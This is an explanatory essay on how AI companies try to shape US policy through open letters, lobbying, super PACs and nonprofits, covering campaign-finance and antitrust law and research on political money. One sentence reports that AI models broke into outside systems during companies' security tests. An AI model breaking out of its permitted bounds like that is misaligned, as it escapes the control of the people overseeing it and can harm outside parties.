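# AI companies' open letters and political spending: which changes policy

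## Two ways for AI companies to influence policy

AI companies try to influence AI policy in two main ways. One is the open letter, a published statement, signed by several people or organisations, that asks a government, a company or the public to do something. The other is money, which the companies, their executives and their investors put into lobbying, advocacy groups and election campaigns. In the United States, much of the money concerns federal preemption, the question of whether a national law should override the AI laws that states have been passing.

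On 24 July 2026, dozens of firms signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which defends open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Four days later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed the first letter and 1,324 employees had signed the second, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta also published their own blueprints within the same fortnight, and Axios mapped the competing positions in *AI's manifesto war*.

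Meanwhile, the AI industry was spending money on the midterm elections. The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026) names Leading the Future as the main network. OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund it. It mainly wanted a single national framework in place of state rules. A rival network, Public First, wanted tighter regulation and received money from Anthropic and its chief executive.

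AI companies have limited money, and officials will give them only limited attention and goodwill, so it matters whether open letters or political spending changes policy, and whether each helps or hinders the other. A letter can give a legislator a respectable public reason for a vote that a donor also wants. It may no longer do so once people know that the signers are also paying to defeat those who disagree with them.

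### What each instrument can deliver

An open letter is a company letter when firms sign it, or when chief executives sign on their behalf. It quickly shows officials where an industry stands, including which firms are missing. Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that Google and OpenAI joined the open-weights letter over the weekend after its launch and Anthropic did not. But signing commits a firm to very little. The signers asked policymakers to widen access to computing power, invest in shared training resources and avoid "premature restrictions on open models", and promised nothing specific in return. Many of them would gain from what they asked for, so a careful official will discount the letter somewhat. A firm's signature under a request for lighter rules is close to the opposite of a costly signal, which is an action that persuades because someone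 who did not mean it would be unlikely to make the sacrifice it requires.

Employees sign a staff letter in their own names, whether or not their employer agrees. The signers of the pacing letter addressed the government and could offer it testimony from people who see the technology early. Staff can also address their employer. In 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. An employer has more reason than a government to listen to its staff, because it needs them. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's view that activism in the field has drawn on a coherent shared culture and the scarcity of AI talent.

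Critics reply that staff letters serve the companies anyway, by inviting rules that suit incumbents or by advertising how powerful the products are. O'Callahan (2026), a signer, rejects this in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, saying that every signer O'Callahan knows is sincere. That may well be right, but officials must still decide whether the signers are correct about the danger.

Protest is a stronger sign of commitment than a letter because participants lose revenue or pay, and possibly their jobs. In a blackout, websites close or cover their pages, as Wikipedia did for a day in January 2012 to oppose two copyright bills. In a walkout, staff stop work for a few hours. Staff can also refuse to work on a particular project. A blackout also reaches users, who may then call their representatives, but it is hard to repeat because users who keep losing a service will probably start to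 blame its provider.

Lobbying is direct contact with lawmakers or officials, usually by paid staff, to influence a law or decision. Its advantage over an open letter is that a lobbyist can offer wording for one clause of a bill, hear the objection and come back with another version. The U.S. *Lobbying Disclosure Act* defines a "lobbying contact" as a communication to certain officials, on a client's behalf, about such matters as legislation, regulation or a federal contract. It exempts material that the sender makes available to the public, so an open letter is not a lobbying contact even if the signers address it to the President. The Act counts people as lobbyists only if they are paid, make more than one contact and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who flies in for a day of White House meetings usually doesn't meet that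 definition.

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Registering as a Super PAC*, it may accept money from individuals, corporations and unions, but may not give money to federal candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. Instead, it makes independent expenditures, typically on advertisements that openly call for a candidate's election or defeat. It must name its donors, but this does not always reveal where the money originally came from, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

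A super PAC can perhaps shift votes in a close race, and it can also frighten legislators who are not in one. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the model that the AI groups took from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC: build a very large fund, punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and spend on allies in both parties. If the threat works, some legislators will change their votes without facing an advertisement, and spending records will not show that influence.

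A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named after a clause of the tax code, is an advocacy group that may do some election work. The federal tax agency, the IRS, lets such a group make lobbying its primary activity, but not campaigning. The limit on campaigning is unclear. The law firm Steptoe notes that the IRS has indicated a ceiling of half the group's activities, while others suggest 30 or 40 percent. These groups appeal to donors partly because they offer privacy. A group reports its substantial donors to the IRS, but the public generally does not learn who they are, as Chung (2024) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. Political networks therefore often contain both forms. Leading the Future has a linked nonprofit, Build American AI, which need not publish its donors, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*.

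Donors can also restrict their gifts more tightly than the law does. Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to the nonprofit Public First Action on condition that none of it influences the election of any candidate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money to the affiliated super PAC (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026). The super PAC may spend that money for or against candidates. Anthropic's condition does not apply to money that either group receives from other donors.

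### Attention, access, elections and law

People who say a letter or donation "worked" may mean different things. The easiest result to achieve is attention. Anthropic described its July donation as one way to "raise the salience" of the debate over AI policy. By that standard, the donation succeeds if more people talk about the subject, even if no bill passes for years.

Access means that officials agree to meet with a company. In the last week of July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was on Capitol Hill, and he had talked with the White House about tools for pacing AI, the subject of the staff letter. But Axios reported that his main topic with the administration was a preview of OpenAI's next big model, which officials would presumably have wanted to hear about even without the letter.

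Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November 2026 lost, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Even if all of them had won, their election alone would not have changed any law, because a new member of Congress has one vote and may wait a long time for a chance to cast it on AI.

Most donors and signers ultimately want to change a law or what a company does. Blocking a law that would otherwise have passed also counts. In 2025 the firms that wanted federal preemption had plenty of access in Washington, but the Senate still voted 99 to 1 to strip a preemption provision from a bill. Leading the Future launched the following month. The Next Web interprets the election spending as a response to that defeat.

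### Why influence is hard to prove

Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, takes influence to mean an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. So a company that got the policy it wanted had influence only if its actions helped bring that policy about.

The win rate a super PAC publicizes is weak evidence that its money affected elections, because donors like to back likely winners, who will be in office afterwards and may remember the help. Suppose a super PAC supports 100 candidates. Ninety are in safe seats, where each has a 98 percent chance of winning without its help, and ten are in competitive races, where each has a 50 percent chance. If the money does nothing, the super PAC can expect about 93 wins. If the money is very effective and raises the chance in every competitive race to 60 percent, it can expect about 94.

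This problem arises in practice. Shortly before the November vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and that the biggest network's general-election money was mostly in safe seats. A group's record can also understate its influence. A group that spends only on allies who are in trouble will have a poor record even if its advertisements help, and a national swing against one party can defeat candidates regardless of spending.

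It is hard to tell whether an open letter changed policy, because people organise letters when an issue is already rising and colleagues will sign and reporters will call. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by the end of July 2026 momentum for a pause or a pacing mechanism had already reached a "historic tipping point". OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that models had broken into outside systems during security tests, and the administration was close to issuing a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models. The staff letter was fairly modest. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help in building the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. If Washington later builds such tools, the letter may be one reason, but so may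 the alarming events that led employees to sign it, since officials read about them too.

Dür points out that a group that fails to get what it wants may still have stopped its opponents from getting something worse. Spending can also create opposition. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, and that its organisers credited a backlash against pro-AI super PACs. Fundraisers have every reason to say this, but if they are even partly right, the industry's spending helped its opponents raise money.

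Luck also matters. In a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compared two long American campaigns, for health care reform and for a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions. Both had large budgets, broad coalitions and years of preparation. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They allow that the difference "may have been mainly a function of dumb luck", and warn that many groups claim to be the decisive force behind any success.

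Participants' own accounts are weak evidence of who influenced a policy. Lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to please the people who pay them or play it down to avoid provoking a rival, and decision-makers like to say that nobody influenced them. A lack of visible lobbying doesn't show that a group lacks influence either. In Dür's example, European officials are likely to anticipate the farm lobby's reaction before they propose a farm policy reform, so the lobby may get its way with little effort.

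### A test for each case

Researchers have no instrument that gets round all of this. Dür reviews three methods: tracing the steps from a group's action to the decision, asking people who had influence, and comparing the outcome with what each group wanted. Each has serious gaps, and Dür recommends combining them. For letters and political money, much of that advice comes down to four questions, which apply as well to the 2012 blackout as to the 2026 midterms:

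1. What did the signers or donors ask for?
2. What happened afterwards?
3. What else could explain it?
4. What would probably have happened without the letter or the money?

It helps to establish first what a group asked for, because the standard for judging its success can shift. Dür describes a forum of oil companies that wanted to stop a European compensation fund for oil spills and to move decisions to the international level. It got both, so measured against its own request it did very well. The case study still concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions.

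The hardest question is what would have happened without the letter or the spending, and the answer is always an estimate. If a bill already had a 60 percent chance of failing and a letter raised that to 70 percent, the letter accounts for only ten percentage points of the chance of defeat. Private lobbying may leave no public trace, so gaps in the record should lower confidence both that a company had influence and that it didn't.

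In 2018 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a US Defense Department project to classify drone video, and Google left. According to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), workers first leaked information to the media and signed the letter only after the press had reported on it. Without this pressure Google would probably have continued, since its managers had chosen the work and the objections came from their subordinates. The employees' campaign therefore deserves a good deal of credit, though nobody can say how much is due to the letter rather than the leaks and press coverage. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, so the campaign changed Google's conduct but not the government's policy.

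## What AI companies could spend and what the law allows

AI companies spend little on lobbying compared with what they own. The table below gives their latest full-year federal totals. Five of the totals come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, which took them from disclosure filings. The Anthropic figure is the sum of four quarterly filings republished on LegiList.

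| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | up about 8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | up nearly 12% |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | down 2% |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | nearly eight times as much |
| Anthropic | $3.13 million | more than four times as much |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | up about 70% |

Bloomberg's totals, which DeepLearning.AI repeats in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, are lower, at $13.10 million for Alphabet and $9.36 million for Microsoft. The difference is probably due to how subsidiaries and outside lobbying firms are counted. A company's own report should already include what it paid those firms, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, so adding the firms' reports counts that money twice.

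The six companies' $64 million was about 1.2 percent of the $5.33 billion that all organisations reported for 2025, and not all of it concerned AI policy. Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy as well as AI transparency in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In its first-quarter report, Anthropic listed among its subjects defense procurement and "Supply Chain Risk", which a supplier raises to protect its sales.

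Lobbying spending is growing fastest at the newer companies. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the watchdog group POGO. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta still spent the most of any Big Tech firm that quarter, $5.9 million.

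### How much more they could spend

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The $40 million it has given to Public First Action is about 0.05 percent of that sum, equivalent to a household with $100,000 in savings donating $50. One percent of the offering would be about $810 million, roughly six times what Leading the Future had announced raising by February 2026.

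Anthropic presumably wants most of the $81 billion for computing power, but it clearly has enough cash to spend more on politics. So does Meta, which committed $110 million to its own network of super PACs, according to Axios' guide to the AI political groups. That is about four times the record amount Meta spent on lobbying in 2025.

Lobbying totals also leave out super PAC spending and company donations to projects such as President Trump's White House ballroom. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) suggests that these may have more influence than lobbying, because the White House has largely dictated AI policy.

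### The rules on election money

A corporation may not give its own money to a federal candidate, a party committee or an ordinary political action committee, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *Before Contributing to a Super PAC this Election Season* (2022). It may set up and pay the running costs of a committee that its senior executives and eligible employees fund voluntarily. That committee can give candidates only small, capped amounts. OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it has no such committee and has given nothing to candidates or super PACs.

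Two court decisions in 2010 allowed companies to spend much more on elections. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court ruled that the government may not limit what corporations spend on election messages they produce independently of candidates. The majority reasoned that such spending does not create the risk of a corrupt bargain that a direct gift to a candidate does. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to donations and ruled that the government may not cap gifts to groups that only spend independently. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) extended the ruling to corporate donors, and such groups became known as super PACs. A company with no federal contracts can therefore give a super PAC any amount, but it still may not give money to a candidate for Congress.

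Companies that sell to the federal government, however, may not give to federal candidates, parties or super PACs, or pay for their own independent expenditures, according to the FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)*. The ban starts when an agency asks for bids or negotiations begin, whichever comes first. It lasts until the contractor finishes the work or the negotiations end, so it temporarily covers losing bidders too. A federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2015, five years after *Citizens United*.

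The ban does not apply to state or local elections, and a contractor's officers, shareholders and employees may give their own money. Contractors may also lobby. The exemption for state and local elections is important for AI because states have written most of the laws the industry wants to override. In California alone, technology interests spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026).

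The penalties for breaking the ban are small. In 2017 the FEC fined a construction company $34,000 for giving $200,000 to a super PAC, according to the Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year*. The Campaign Legal Center, which supports the ban, says the agency does not actively search campaign reports for illegal gifts. However, the agency voted 6–0 to punish a large oil company over small and isolated contracts, as the law firm Wiley describes in *FEC Punishes Major Oil Company for Super PAC Contributions*. A $34,000 fine would be trivial for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The larger danger is probably that a violation would give hostile officials a reason to cut off its contracts.

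### Whether the contractor ban explains who gives

The ban on contributions from federal contractors may explain the pattern of AI donations. Anthropic won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* suggested that the company might avoid the ban by giving to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which could pass the money to a super PAC under the nonprofit's name. A campaign finance specialist at the advocacy group Public Citizen told the paper that it would still be illegal for Anthropic to earmark money for the super PAC. OpenAI also has a Pentagon contract, and its president, Greg Brockman, gave his own money to Leading the Future. In Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026), a lawyer who advises on these rules says they are why contractors'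 executives appear so often as individual donors.

The ban is certainly enough to stop either company from giving to a federal super PAC while it holds or seeks federal contracts, but whether it explains the pattern is conjecture. According to Maio's *The Shell Game*, OpenAI has said that it wants to keep its political spending under direct oversight, and it could want that even if it had no federal contracts. Brockman may simply have wanted to give. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes how separate his giving is from the company, because OpenAI's head of global affairs advised on creating the network.

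The workaround theory doesn't fit Anthropic's donations well, because the company barred the nonprofit from using them in elections. In Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, a spokesperson first described the condition as covering federal elections, the same elections the contractor ban covers. By July 2026 Anthropic was saying that neither donation could be used in state or local races either, where the company could have spent freely under federal law. Legal caution may explain a condition limited to federal elections, but it can't by itself explain one that also covers state and local races.

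A restricted gift can still help an election campaign indirectly. If Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's public education work, the nonprofit can use more of its other donors' money to support candidates. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Anthropic's support could have made that transfer easier even if none of the money came from Anthropic.

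### What a stock-market listing changes

Going public does not change how much a company may give, and federal securities law has no general rule requiring public companies to disclose all their political spending. Shareholders can propose a vote on disclosure, though such votes are usually advisory, and they can sell their shares if they think a political fight is hurting the business. Courts give directors wide latitude over political spending. Anthropic's directors have somewhat more than most because the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

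Public statements become riskier once a company is listed. It can then be sued for misleading investors about something important, so its lawyers will compare any open letter about the dangers of AI with the risks described in its financial reports. Its share price also quickly shows how much investors think a quarrel with the government will cost.

The listing's largest effect may be on personal giving. Before it, Anthropic's founders and staff held much of their wealth in shares they could not easily sell. Once any restrictions on selling expire, they can sell those shares and give the money to super PACs. The contractor ban prohibits the company from making such donations, but not its founders and staff.

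### Asking together and slowing down together

Companies that act jointly also have to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it does not prohibit joint lobbying. In the 1950s a group of railroads paid for a publicity campaign to turn legislators and the public against long-distance trucking, and the truckers sued. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1961, holding that the Act does not cover a joint effort to persuade the government, even if the companies aim to hurt a competitor. The Court confirmed in 1965 that this applies to lobbying executive officials, and lawyers call the rule the Noerr-Pennington doctrine after the two cases. The doctrine does not protect shams, such as baseless lawsuits that a company files only to burden a rival with legal costs.

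The doctrine therefore protects Microsoft's open-weights letter, and it would equally protect a joint letter from all frontier developers asking Congress to slow them down.

The antitrust protection for joint lobbying would not cover an agreement among the developers to slow down on their own. Suppose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to release a more capable model for six months. They would be withholding products that customers want, and good motives might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that a defendant can't justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers might do better with a narrower agreement, say on a common safety test, that left them free to compete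 on everything else. The outcome would still be uncertain, and a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the damages.

Competitors also take a legal risk if they jointly stop work to pressure the government. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients at public expense, refused new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did. The Supreme Court later held that the boycott was illegal, although the lawyers had wanted new legislation. If AI companies jointly switched off their chatbots until Congress passed a bill that would make them money, their case would look similar. A one-day protest with a purely political aim would have a better defense, because the Court has protected some political boycotts.

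A company that slows down alone avoids this problem, since the relevant part of the Act requires an agreement. Companies that want to slow down together could ask Congress for an exemption. They could also ask the Justice Department for a letter saying it does not intend to sue, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. Gold reported that AI developers were discussing antitrust in Washington by October 2026, but the White House has refused them relief.

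### Resources other than money

Officials need people who can explain AI to them. A lobbyist for the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Axios that demand for education about it had "shot through the roof". Frontier developers know things few outsiders can, such as how an unreleased model behaved in tests, and a briefing costs them almost no money. But they risk their credibility, because an official who catches a company exaggerating will discount its next warning or reassurance. Disclosing evidence of danger can also scare customers and help people suing the company.

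Employees can also write letters and donate money, but their companies don't control either. In early 2026, Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to keep to the same limits as Anthropic on military uses of AI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed*. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also gave more than $2 million to Public First's super PAC in the second quarter. If an employer organised such a letter, the letter would no longer be independent testimony, and an employer that reimbursed the donations would probably break the law. Signers risk their careers. Those who resign in protest may impress legislators, but they give up their influence inside the company.

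A company whose chatbot has a vast audience could reach more people through it than through any advertisement. It could show every user a notice about a bill and a button to call Congress. If the notice urged people to vote for or against a federal candidate, it would be an independent expenditure, which the FEC forbids federal contractors to make, including through an app. A notice about a bill would not be an independent expenditure, but it can backfire. In March 2024 TikTok urged its users to call Congress about a bill that would force its Chinese owner to sell it. Users flooded congressional offices with calls, which demonstrated the power over users that already worried legislators, and a House committee approved the bill 50–0 the same day. An AI company that slanted its chatbot's answers about a bill would invite a worse reaction and risk losing its users' trust.

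A company can also make a safety commitment on its own, such as refusing to release a model that fails a test or to sell it for certain uses. This is a costly signal if the company loses business by keeping its word, and the loss can be large. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use in February 2026, OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract within hours (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*). Tillipman (2026), who describes American AI policy as "regulation by contract", reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology.

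The government can also act against companies that do not depend on its contracts. Axios reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that led to its models going offline. The controls may not have been retaliation, but they show how much an AI company has to lose. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the news site NOTUS that the administration wants "to dictate in very specific ways what companies do". A company that fears this treatment has a reason to sign a letter only when many others do, because dozens of firms are harder to punish than one.

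## What research has measured about money, lobbying and joint appeals

Researchers have studied separately whether political money buys meetings with officials, legislators' votes or a better chance that a friendly candidate wins. Donors get better meetings, but most studies that look for bought votes don't find them. Campaign advertising changes few minds when voters already know the candidates and their parties, and probably changes more when they don't.

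All of this research is difficult because donors mostly give to politicians who already agree with them, so a politician who sides with a donor might have done so anyway. The most useful studies found a way around this problem.

### Who gets a meeting

The cleanest evidence is about access to officials, because researchers could test it in an experiment. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted members of the House of Representatives to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. In each of 191 districts, the group found about a dozen of its members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to meet their representative's office. In the summer of 2013, it emailed all 191 offices to ask for a meeting. The emails were essentially identical, except that they described the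 visitors as "active political donors" to 64 randomly chosen offices and as "concerned constituents" to the other 127.

Of the 64 offices that expected donors, eight (12.5 percent) sent the representative or the chief of staff, compared with three (2.4 percent) of the 127 that expected constituents. Because these counts are small, the true ratio could be a good deal higher or lower than five to one, but a gap this large would have arisen by chance less than 1 percent of the time if the label had made no difference. The label mainly changed who attended and had little effect on whether an office granted a meeting at all (48 percent did for donors and 43 percent for constituents).

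The emails did not say that the visitors had donated to that particular representative. A donor who delivers a large check in person presumably gets at least as much attention, so the experiment may well understate the effect of large donations. On the other hand, every office belonged to the same party and the email presented the visitors as part of the representative's base, so a company approaching a hostile legislator might have less success. Kalla and Broockman also note that offices could have read the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill, and so responded to its commitment as well as its money.

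The experiment provides almost no evidence on whether access changes laws. Only nine legislators, an equal share of each group, cosponsored the bill during the study, and the House never voted on it.

The largest AI companies can already get meetings because officials want to hear about their next models. Donations probably make more difference to a small AI company, or to an advocacy group with no new model to show.

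### Whether donations change votes

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, reviewed nearly 40 articles on whether donations affect how members of Congress vote. The articles covered topics such as dairy subsidies, gun control, banking and missiles, and mostly examined the capped donations that ordinary political action committees make to candidates. In three cases out of four, donations had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position.

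Ansolabehere and his co-authors then ran their own analysis, using the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members from 1978 to 1994. The scores run from 0 to 100 according to how often a member votes the Chamber's way. When they compared members while allowing for party and district, an extra $60,000 from corporate committees was associated with a change of at most 2 points. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican was associated with a change of more than 30. The link between donations and scores disappeared when they compared each member with the same member in other years, which removes any fixed difference in belief between legislators who attract business money and those who don't.

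This fits a puzzle the economist Gordon Tullock posed in 1972. If donations bought policy, they would be such a bargain that companies would give far more than they do. In the 2000 elections, candidates, parties and groups raised about $3 billion, while the federal government spent about $2 trillion that year. Only 4 percent of committee donations to congressional candidates came near the legal limit, and 40 percent of the Fortune 500 companies had no committee. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most people give to politics much as they give to charity, because they care about the cause, a friend asked them and they can afford it.

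Donations may decide some votes. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that the sugar subsidy, which survived a 1985 House vote by 267 to 146, would have lost 203 to 210 without the industry's donations. If he is right, $192,000 in donations preserved a benefit worth more than $5 billion over five years. Such an effect is most believable on issues like sugar, where the subsidy was worth a lot to a few producers and cost each voter too little to notice. A tax rule for data centers might be similar. Federal preemption of state AI laws is less so, because governors, parents' groups and newspapers all pay attention to it.

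More recent work gives money a larger role. Lalisse (2022), in *Measuring the Impact of Campaign Finance on Congressional Voting*, trained a machine-learning model on campaign finance data and the text of bills. The model predicted votes in Congress with more than 90 percent accuracy, and the interests that funded a legislator's campaigns helped to predict the legislator's votes even after the model accounted for party and other information. This challenges the view that money is irrelevant, but it doesn't show that donations changed any votes. A list of funders may describe a legislator's beliefs more precisely than a party label does. For example, if oil companies give to Democrats who already support the oil industry, the donations will predict those Democrats' votes even if they don't influence them.

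The older null results are also weaker evidence about super PACs than they might seem. In the 2000 elections, political action committees spent only about $20 million on independent expenditures. By 2012 independent groups were spending over $1 billion, according to Kalla and Broockman, and Leading the Future alone has since raised several times the 2000 figure. The charity explanation also fits the average donor of 2000, who gave about $115, better than it fits an investor who gives millions to a group with a single legislative aim.

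Studies that compare legislators by the money spent on them also miss those who change their votes out of fear of a super PAC. Kalla and Broockman liken this mistake to concluding that guns play little part in robbery because robbers seldom fire them.

Money can also affect how hard legislators work for a cause without changing their votes. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, quote a lobbyist whose ally in Congress voted the right way on a bill but "did not twist arms" to persuade anyone else. The lobbyist thought the ally wanted to raise money from business, especially high-tech companies. In a study of votes, that legislator would appear uninfluenced by money.

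### Whether advertising changes elections

A super PAC's advertisements can win a seat only if they persuade people or get them to the polls. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined the results of 40 field experiments on persuasion and added nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign sends mail or canvassers to a random selection of voters, and researchers later ask both those voters and the others in the study how they will vote. The table gives the average change in support for the campaign's side among the voters it reached in the earlier experiments.

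| Type of contest and contact | Average effect (percentage points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

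An effect of 0.13 points means a campaign gains about one vote for every 800 people it reaches. In the nine new experiments, which tested doorstep conversations, the average effect in general elections was also about zero.

Early contact with voters may shift opinion only briefly. In a television experiment by Alan Gerber and co-authors, listed in the table, advertisements moved opinion by more than 5 points when the researchers measured it immediately, but the effect had gone when they measured it later. A super PAC that tests its advertisements in June and polls the next day may therefore overestimate their lasting effect or mislead its donors about it.

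Kalla and Broockman attribute this difference to party labels. Most voters in a general election prefer one party and have heard the main arguments from the news by October, so a leaflet gives them little reason to vote for the other party. A new argument is more likely to sway voters in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party, or on a ballot measure, which has no party label.

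The evidence for ballot measures is good. For primaries, the explanation is more convincing than the data. Effects in primaries are probably larger, but the average of 4.5 points is unreliable because it comes from only seven estimates, which range from 0.4 points for recorded phone calls to 42 points for a candidate knocking on doors, and its interval includes zero.

Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade some people even in general elections if the opponent held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign invested heavily in identifying voters who might object to it. This takes skill as well as money. AI super PACs have the money, but supporting AI safety rules is hardly an unusually unpopular position.

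### Television and little-known candidates

Kalla and Broockman had much less evidence on television advertisements, where super PACs spend heavily. Only two of the experiments in the table's first row tested them, and neither was precise enough to detect a half-point change, which could decide a close race.

The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?* describes a later study of television advertising from 2000 to 2018 by the political scientists John Sides and Lynn Vavreck and a co-author. They examined more than 4,500 general-election contests, from the presidency down to state treasurer. Since campaigns may advertise most where they already expect to do well, the researchers compared neighboring counties in the same state that belonged to different television markets. Voters in such counties tend to be similar but see different numbers of advertisements.

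Airing 100 more advertisements than the opponent in the last two months of a campaign raised a presidential candidate's share of the vote by about 0.02 points. The same lead raised a candidate's share by about 0.05 points in a Senate race, 0.08 or 0.09 in a House race and about 0.35 in a race for state treasurer. A House candidate with a lead of 1,000 advertisements would therefore gain nearly 0.9 points. Because the opponent loses the same amount, that is enough to reverse a defeat by about 1.7 points, but it would not change the result for a candidate who is already 20 points ahead.

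Voters knew less about the candidates for lower offices. In one set of surveys, 47 percent of people could not place their House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, so they could still learn something new from an advertisement. Advertisements mostly changed what people thought of the candidates, and the researchers found little sign that the ads worked by getting one party's supporters to vote.

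Each extra vote cost about $365 in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor. At that rate, a $2 million advertising advantage in a Senate race would gain about 10,000 votes. A super PAC would probably pay more per vote, because broadcasters must offer their lowest rates to candidates near an election but not to outside groups.

The television study did not cover primaries, but both explanations apply there. Voters can't use party labels to choose among candidates they often know little about. Turnout is also lower, so a few thousand votes matter more. An AI super PAC that wants to change who sits in Congress would therefore probably have the most effect by spending in competitive primaries. One that wants to influence state AI laws might have even more effect in state legislative races that few voters follow.

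Spending in safe seats can still make sense if a super PAC wants the winner's gratitude. The money then buys access, although it appears to be spent on swinging the election. For the same reason, neither the high win rate that crypto's super PACs promoted in 2024 nor the AI groups' losses in November 2026 are good evidence of whether advertisements work.

### Whether the side with more money wins

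Studies of lobbying tend to look at famous fights, in which the money has already drawn attention. Baumgartner and his co-authors looked for typical ones. They chose organisations from disclosure reports, giving the most active a better chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade relations with China to the payment of clinical social workers in nursing facilities. Between 1999 and 2002 the researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue into "sides", 214 in all, and followed the issues for four years.

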